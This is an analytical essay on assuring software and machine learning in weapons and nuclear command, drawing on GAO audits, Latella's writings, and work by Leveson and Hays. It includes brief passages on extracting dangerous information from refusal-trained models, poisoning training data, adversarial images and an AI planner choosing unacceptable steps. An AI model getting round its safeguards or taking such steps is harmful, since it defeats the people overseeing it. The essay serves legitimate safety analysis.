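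Latella gives most space to nuclear weapons. GAO assessed whether the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring continuously. The agency fully followed four of them for its ordinary office and design computers. By March 2022 it had put one in place for the digital technology in nuclear weapons, or in contact with them, and was working on the other five. In mid-2023 it was still making an inventory of these systems and of its industrial control systems, and estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of industrial control systems. Officials said some older weapons contain very little digital technology. The new weapons due from 2030 may contain more.

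These findings concern management, so they don't establish whether an agency's weapons are sound. An agency with a monitoring strategy can still miss an intruder, but without monitoring it can't easily tell whether its weapons are sound or an intruder has got in.

The Pentagon also recorded more than 12,000 cyber incidents between 2015 and 2021. According to Latella, someone successfully installed malicious software in 11,644 of them, and an intruder gained the highest level of access in 100. (His percentages imply a slightly lower total of about 11,900.) The yearly count fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021, but the records are too poor to conclude that security improved. About 91% of the reports lacked the date of discovery, and 68% lacked information on the method of attack. Of 30 incidents that the Pentagon considered critical, 29 did not lead to the required report to commanders.

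The incident count can't be read as a failure rate for weapons, because most of the incidents may have involved office computers and a rate would need a denominator, such as hours of operation or attempted attacks. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the United States, as Latella acknowledges. He sees no reason to think that other countries do better, though data on them are harder to find. His guess is reasonable, but the American reports can't confirm it. They exist because Congress has auditors who publish their findings, and the software in a country without such auditors might be better or much worse.

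Latella also reports progress, including better recruitment of specialists and uneven improvement in weapons programmes. In 2023, however, six of 25 Pentagon IT programmes GAO reviewed had no approved cybersecurity strategy, and several still had none in February 2024. In May 2025 GAO was still reminding the Pentagon to align its systems so it could see all incident reports in one place.

### From insecure software to nuclear war

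Latella connects these weaknesses to nuclear war in two ways, one of which is through declared policy. He notes that the American Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2018 and 2022 allow for nuclear use in extreme circumstances, which can include a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure, nuclear forces, or command and warning systems. All of these depend on computers, so a cyberattack might provoke a nuclear reply. According to the Benton Institute's *Pentagon cyberdefenses weak, report warns*, the Defense Science Board explicitly wanted the United States to keep the threat of a nuclear strike as a deterrent to a major cyberattack. The policy is on record, although the Board only advises. It is conjecture that a president would carry out the threat, and Latella calls the link to nuclear war direct but only potential.

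Cyber weapons can also add to the danger by creating doubt. A cyber weapon can lie dormant, so a government may not know that an adversary has already attacked it, and it will struggle to identify the attacker. Following Andrew Futter, Latella argues that in a crisis the mere suspicion of such an attack would make leaders doubt their defences and their early-warning data. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a first strike. A government that loses this confidence may be tempted to strike first or may refuse to reduce its arsenal, and either would make accidental use more likely.

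The vulnerabilities at the start of this chain are well documented. The later steps are arguments about how frightened people would behave, and there is no record to test them against. Leaders who doubt that they could retaliate have a reason to hurry, but they also have a reason to wait if they doubt the warning on their screens. Which doubt would dominate probably depends on the forces involved. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait longer, provided it can still get an order to them.

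In a *Scienza e Pace* review (Amoroso, Calogero and colleagues, 2022) of a book by the security scholar Herbert Lin, Latella wrote that replacing analogue components with digital ones in the American nuclear system will certainly introduce vulnerabilities. He added that planners were making the problem worse by merging nuclear command systems with conventional ones. If the same network serves both, an attacker who wants to disrupt a conventional campaign may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Lin recommends not using nuclear assets for conventional purposes, even where this is technically possible, a measure governments could adopt without verifying any code.

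### The cost of proof

Latella says that design-stage methods are rare because they are seen as expensive. That perception seems partly out of date, judging by the formally verified kernel seL4. Heiser (2020), one of its developers, put its cost at about $400 per line of code, compared with $100 to $150 for Pistachio, a related kernel without such proofs, and $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial kernel for high-security uses. At $400 per line, 10,000 lines cost about $4 million, which is small for a weapons programme. But the F-35 fighter needs at least eight million lines, and verifying them all would cost $3.2 billion at the same rate, or more if the effort grew faster than the code.

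Boeing's engineers avoided most of this expense by isolating the untrusted software instead of verifying it. Klein and colleagues say that developers can now build systems on seL4 for less than traditional testing would cost, but they helped create seL4, so an independent comparison would be useful. The method also works only where isolation is enough to secure the required property. If safety depends on what many large components do, somebody has to verify those components too.

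AI may reduce the labour of writing proofs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Engineers don't need to trust the agents, because a proof checker rejects a faulty step no matter who wrote it, and this is equally true of proofs about software. If AI can write proofs about a weapon's code at a similar pace, the labour involved will no longer be a good excuse for omitting them.

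Proofs about weapons differ from proofs in algebra, where mathematicians had already agreed on the statement of the theorem. To state the right theorem about the Patriot, someone would have had to foresee that a crew might leave the system running for more than four days.

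## Whether machine learning in weapons can be assured

Machine learning is most useful for tasks where a verifier has no precise specification to work from. Latella and colleagues describe such tasks in their 2023 chapter as often easy for people but hard to express in logical rules. For example, nobody has managed to define a picture of a school bus in terms of pixel brightness, whereas engineers could have specified how accurate the Patriot's clock needed to be.

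Their example is recognising handwritten digits. A programmer gives the computer a large set of images, each labelled with the correct digit. The computer treats each image as a list of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means changing them step by step to reduce a cost function, which measures how wrong the program's answers are. The programmer then tests the program on new images. Good results show that it is usually right about images like those, but they don't guarantee that it will be right about any particular image.

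### The argument of 2023

Latella and his co-authors first argue that training works only if the examples resemble what the machine will later encounter, and that good examples are especially hard to get from a battlefield. Different algorithms can also give quite different answers to the same problem, so the result depends partly on the skill of whoever chose the algorithm. After training, not even the programmers can in practice work out why a given input produces a given output. Some errors are also gross, as in a well-known experiment where changes to pixels too slight to matter to a person made a program classify a school bus as an ostrich.

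An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. The chapter cites work on fooling surveillance cameras by altering the scene in front of them instead of the digital image. An enemy who can tamper with the training data may also cause a sensor to classify friends as enemies.

Latella and colleagues conclude that machine learning can support decisions, for instance by suggesting how to classify a scene, but that relying on it alone is extremely risky. Given the state of the art they describe, they reject using it for critical functions such as selecting and striking targets. They present this as a technical conclusion, separate from the ethical and legal objections.

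Human perception is opaque too. A gunner can't explain how he recognises a tank, yet armies trust gunners after training and testing them. Opacity in a machine learning system prevents people from justifying trust by reading the program and reasoning about it. That loss would be tolerable if testing were enough, so the argument also depends on the premise that it isn't.

### What has changed since

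The chapter's remarks on general AI are its most outdated. According to the chapter, no system could transfer what it had learned in one field to another, and a network learning a new task typically forgot the old ones. General-purpose language models now work across mathematics, programming and science, and have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest.

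Latella had noticed the change by 2024, when he reviewed the computer scientist Nello Cristianini's book *Machina Sapiens* in the IRIAD Review issue *Le rotte del Nord tra ghiacci, geografia e strategie*. He reported without objection that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in medicine and law, and that language models had acquired abilities their builders hadn't predicted. He worried about control. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous information stays inside it, and users can find ways to get it out. A model that plans its own intermediate steps may also choose an unacceptable step towards a legitimate goal. He praised Cristianini for admitting that nobody yet knows how these systems really work.

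AI models have become more capable without becoming equally consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

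Random errors would account for most of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four questions in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If the errors had been confined to a few hard types of question, the consistent score would have stayed near 97%. So the errors seem to be scattered, which makes assurance harder because an engineer can't list the dangerous questions and keep the machine away from them. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use, let alone for a military target recogniser. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the ability that a weapon choosing its own targets would most need.

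The claim about opacity has held up better. In his IRIAD Review article, Latella reports that researchers working with models much smaller than those in use had traced the handling of syntax to particular parts of a language model, while the handling of meaning seemed to be spread across the whole. "Black box" is therefore a little too strong, but an inspector still can't read a network as he would read the Patriot's source code.

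A designer can make use of disagreement between algorithms by running several and alerting a person when their answers differ. This fails when they all make the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written programs for a simple anti-missile problem and found that they failed together more often than chance would predict. Neural networks have a similar weakness, since an altered image that causes an error in one often causes errors in others.

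### Why a tiny change can have a large effect

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed an explanation for the ostrich error in 2014. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a program multiplies each value by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds the results to get a score for "ostrich" against "bus". Suppose someone then changes every value by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one step out of 255 and invisible to a person.

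If the changes are random, most cancel out, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 0.016. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, their effects add up, and the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. In a program that treats scores as logarithms of odds, that increase multiplies the odds of "ostrich" by about 400. Many real networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave roughly like one over small changes.

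The attacker changes no pixel by more than random noise does, but the effect is almost 400 times greater. A tester who adds random noise to thousands of pictures may therefore find nothing wrong.

### Proving properties of a network

A proof can cover every small change, including the attacker's. Suppose a very small network receives two brightness values, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and calculates

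*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.9)

score = *h*₁ − 0.4*h*₂

Its output is "bus" if the score is positive, and here the score is 0.16. If each value may change by up to 0.05, *h*₁ is at least 0.10 and *h*₂ is at most 0.20, so the score is at least 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. This proves that the output stays "bus" for all of the infinitely many inputs within that range.

With changes of up to 0.07, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.036, which doesn't show whether the answer is safe. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which occurs when *x*₁ is low, with the largest *h*₂, which occurs when *x*₁ is high. The verifier can avoid this by treating separately the cases where *h*₂ is zero and where it is positive. The score is linear in each case, and its true minimum is 0.02, so the answer is still safe. With changes of up to 0.1, the property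 is false, because the verifier finds an adversarial example in which both values are 0.5 and the score is −0.04.

Each unit that might be zero or positive can double the number of cases, so *n* such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. This is state explosion again, though good tools avoid checking most of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units each, built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state in aviation terms what the networks should advise.

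Tools have since grown much more powerful. Their annual competition, which held its sixth edition in 2025, has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters since 2022. The problems for this classifier range from changing one pixel to changing the whole image. In his IRIAD Review article, Latella mentions trillions of parameters for the largest language models, which would make them several thousand times bigger than the classifier.

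Size may turn out to be a lesser obstacle than specifying what to prove, since researchers have overcome problems of size before. The property usually proved for an image classifier is that small changes to a given photograph don't alter the answer. A proof for a photograph of one bus doesn't apply to another bus, or to the same bus in fog. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right, since a network can misclassify a bus and give the same wrong answer after every small change. A commander would like a proof that the weapon never selects a civilian vehicle, but nobody can state that as a condition on pixels.

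### The case for testing

Testing needs no such statement, only someone who can recognise a wrong answer. It also works just as well on programs that nobody understands. By the 3/*n* rule from the lift example, a buyer who wants fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs 30,000 faultless trials. If one trial fails, the buyer needs about 47,000 in total. If the engineers retrain the network to fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly, should start the trials again.

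Numbers of this size are within reach. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 100 million miles, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Deaths are rarer, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it was safer than American drivers. Waymo's fleet has now covered more than a third of that distance, though the figure once seemed to be an argument against testing on the road.

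This is good evidence against any claim that nobody can assure machine learning in a safety-critical job. The cars depend on learned perception, and their record justifies a good deal of trust in them on the roads where they drive.

Millions of ordinary miles include few road closures or police roadblocks, so they provide little evidence of how a driverless car would behave at one. If a fault appears there, the company can at least stop the service and correct it, but an army in the middle of a battle may not be able to do the same.

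### An enemy, and a weapon that nobody uses

The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a target recogniser fails on one input in a million. Thirty thousand random trials have a 3% chance of revealing the fault. An enemy who discovers such an input can present it every time, which raises the failure rate in battle to close to 100%.

Red teams can search for inputs that make a system fail, and if they find none, that is stronger evidence of reliability than success on random inputs. But no formula converts a month of fruitless attacks by one team into a bound on what a better-funded enemy will find in a year. A type of drone that an army uses thousands of times a month could accumulate a useful record if someone logs the results. But the enemy will be changing its camouflage and decoys in the meantime, so old successes will lose value as evidence in a way that Waymo's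 mostly don't.

Nuclear weapons have almost never been used, so AI for nuclear forces would have little real data to learn from. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, points out that the training data would have to be largely simulated. A network trained this way may do well in the laboratory and fail when conditions change. He mentions a program that beat Atari video games until researchers added one or two random pixels to the screen.

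False alarms make the problem worse. If a warning system examines a thousand events a day and wrongly labels one in a million as an attack, it raises a false alarm about every three years. No country has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack, so any alarm reporting one has been false. A government would need 300 years without a false alarm to show by experience alone that they happen less than once a century.

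### The dispute over AI in nuclear command

The US National Security Commission on AI (2021) argued that a country facing opponents with AI would be inviting disaster if it defended itself without AI, and wanted the Pentagon to be ready by 2025. Latella and colleagues call such positions radical and dangerous. They quote William Roper, then head of a Pentagon technology office, who imagined spending the first day or two of a battle gathering data so that American systems would learn faster than the enemy's. Doing so would partly answer Latella and colleagues' complaint about poor battlefield data, but it would also give the enemy a reason to supply false data.

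The commission makes a serious argument that the chapter doesn't address. The alternative to an imperfect machine may be a slower or more tired human, and against a swarm of incoming drones, a defence that works nine times in ten is much better than none. The commission also considered assurance, devoting a chapter of its own to "justified confidence" in AI. But its argument depends on delay being the greater danger, which is plausible for shooting down drones but much less so for launching nuclear missiles.

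Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, makes a more careful case to the Federation of American Scientists' readers about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. These systems have used automation since the 1950s, when computers first processed radar data for air defence. Hays thinks AI could help distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, let leaders explore an opponent's likely reactions, and reroute messages when an enemy jams a link. He wants the decision left to people, as the head of US Strategic Command promised the Senate in 2025 it would be.

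Hays attaches strict conditions. Leaders must be able to understand why a system gave its assessment, independent teams must attack and audit the system, and nominal human supervision isn't enough, because it often fails under time pressure. He rates predictive maintenance as low risk, and automated threat assessment by opaque models that reduce the time for decisions as high risk. His conditions are sensible, but they exclude more than he seems to recognize. He admits that explaining a system's assessments is a significant challenge, particularly as systems become more capable, so a large neural network may well not qualify for the early-warning role he finds promising.

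In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Leveson, who studied the 27 programs and is now a professor at MIT, argues for keeping AI out of NC3 altogether. In her account, the United States avoided accidental detonations because its engineers used simple mechanical safeguards and kept software out of critical functions. She writes that AI doesn't allow the very high assurance that simple devices do, and won't in the foreseeable future.

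Her best argument is about whole systems, where accidents now often happen even though every component does what its designers specified. In a planned test, a Navy pilot once tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna was in the way, so the software substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. Engineers analysing American missile defence found that if an operator switched off all the rules for discarding old radar tracks, a mistaken command could enable firing with no threat present. Neither case involved machine learning. Adding a component whose behaviour nobody can specify would make such interactions harder to foresee, even if the component were very accurate on its own.

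Her appeal to history is less convincing. By the same 3/*n* rule, fifty years without a catastrophe is evidence only that the annual risk is below about 6%. The stronger evidence for the old safeguards is that engineers could understand them. She also asserts, without showing, that AI will remain impossible to assure. The Waymo record, which postdates her essay, suggests that this claim is too broad for some uses.

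Leveson and Hays could probably agree on maintenance schedules and training simulators, and both reject automated launch. They disagree about warning data, where the distinction that Latella and colleagues draw between supporting a decision and making it is also weakest. A president with a few minutes to decide can't examine the raw radar returns. If a network labels them as an attack, it has formally only given advice, but the president has no independent way to check it. Battistelli and colleagues warn that supervision can become purely symbolic on conventional battlefields too. Rautenbach proposes giving leaders more time, for instance by no longer keeping missiles ready to launch on warning, which would help whether or not the warning came from AI.

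### Whether AI safety research neglects dependability

In a footnote to his 2025 chapter for Battistelli and colleagues, Latella complains that AI researchers have begun to consider reliability and safety without applying what dependability engineers have learned. His example is a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on the risks of superintelligent agents. He also finds it worrying that makers of AI hardware and software don't seem to build in security from the start.

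The complaint has some basis, but work published before Latella's chapter already answers part of it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the principles used for aircraft and other critical systems directly to machine learning, and argue that testing alone is insufficient. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) starts from the engineering of flight controls and examines how far its lessons apply to AI. The complaint fits Bengio poorly, since in 2024 he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes that developers give an AI system a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. This approach is very close to Latella's field and has the same gap between a model and the real world.

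Engineers also can't simply apply their existing knowledge of dependability to AI. At its 89th meeting, IFIP WG 10.4, the international working group on dependable computing, honoured Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, three of the four people whose definition of dependability Latella uses. Participants at the same meeting concluded that AI was now the field's central challenge, and that language models and AI agents fail in ways the field's traditional frameworks don't cover.

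Bloomfield and Rushby's most useful idea from the older tradition is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can assure. In a weapon, a small verified program might block firing outside a fixed area, after a fixed time or without a valid human authorisation. Engineers could specify these limits and prove that the program enforces them, much as they did for the Little Bird's communications. The limits would hold however badly the network performed, provided the position sensor and clock were right. Inside the permitted area, though, the weapon would still need to distinguish a military truck from a school bus, and a guard program that checked this would probably need machine learning too.
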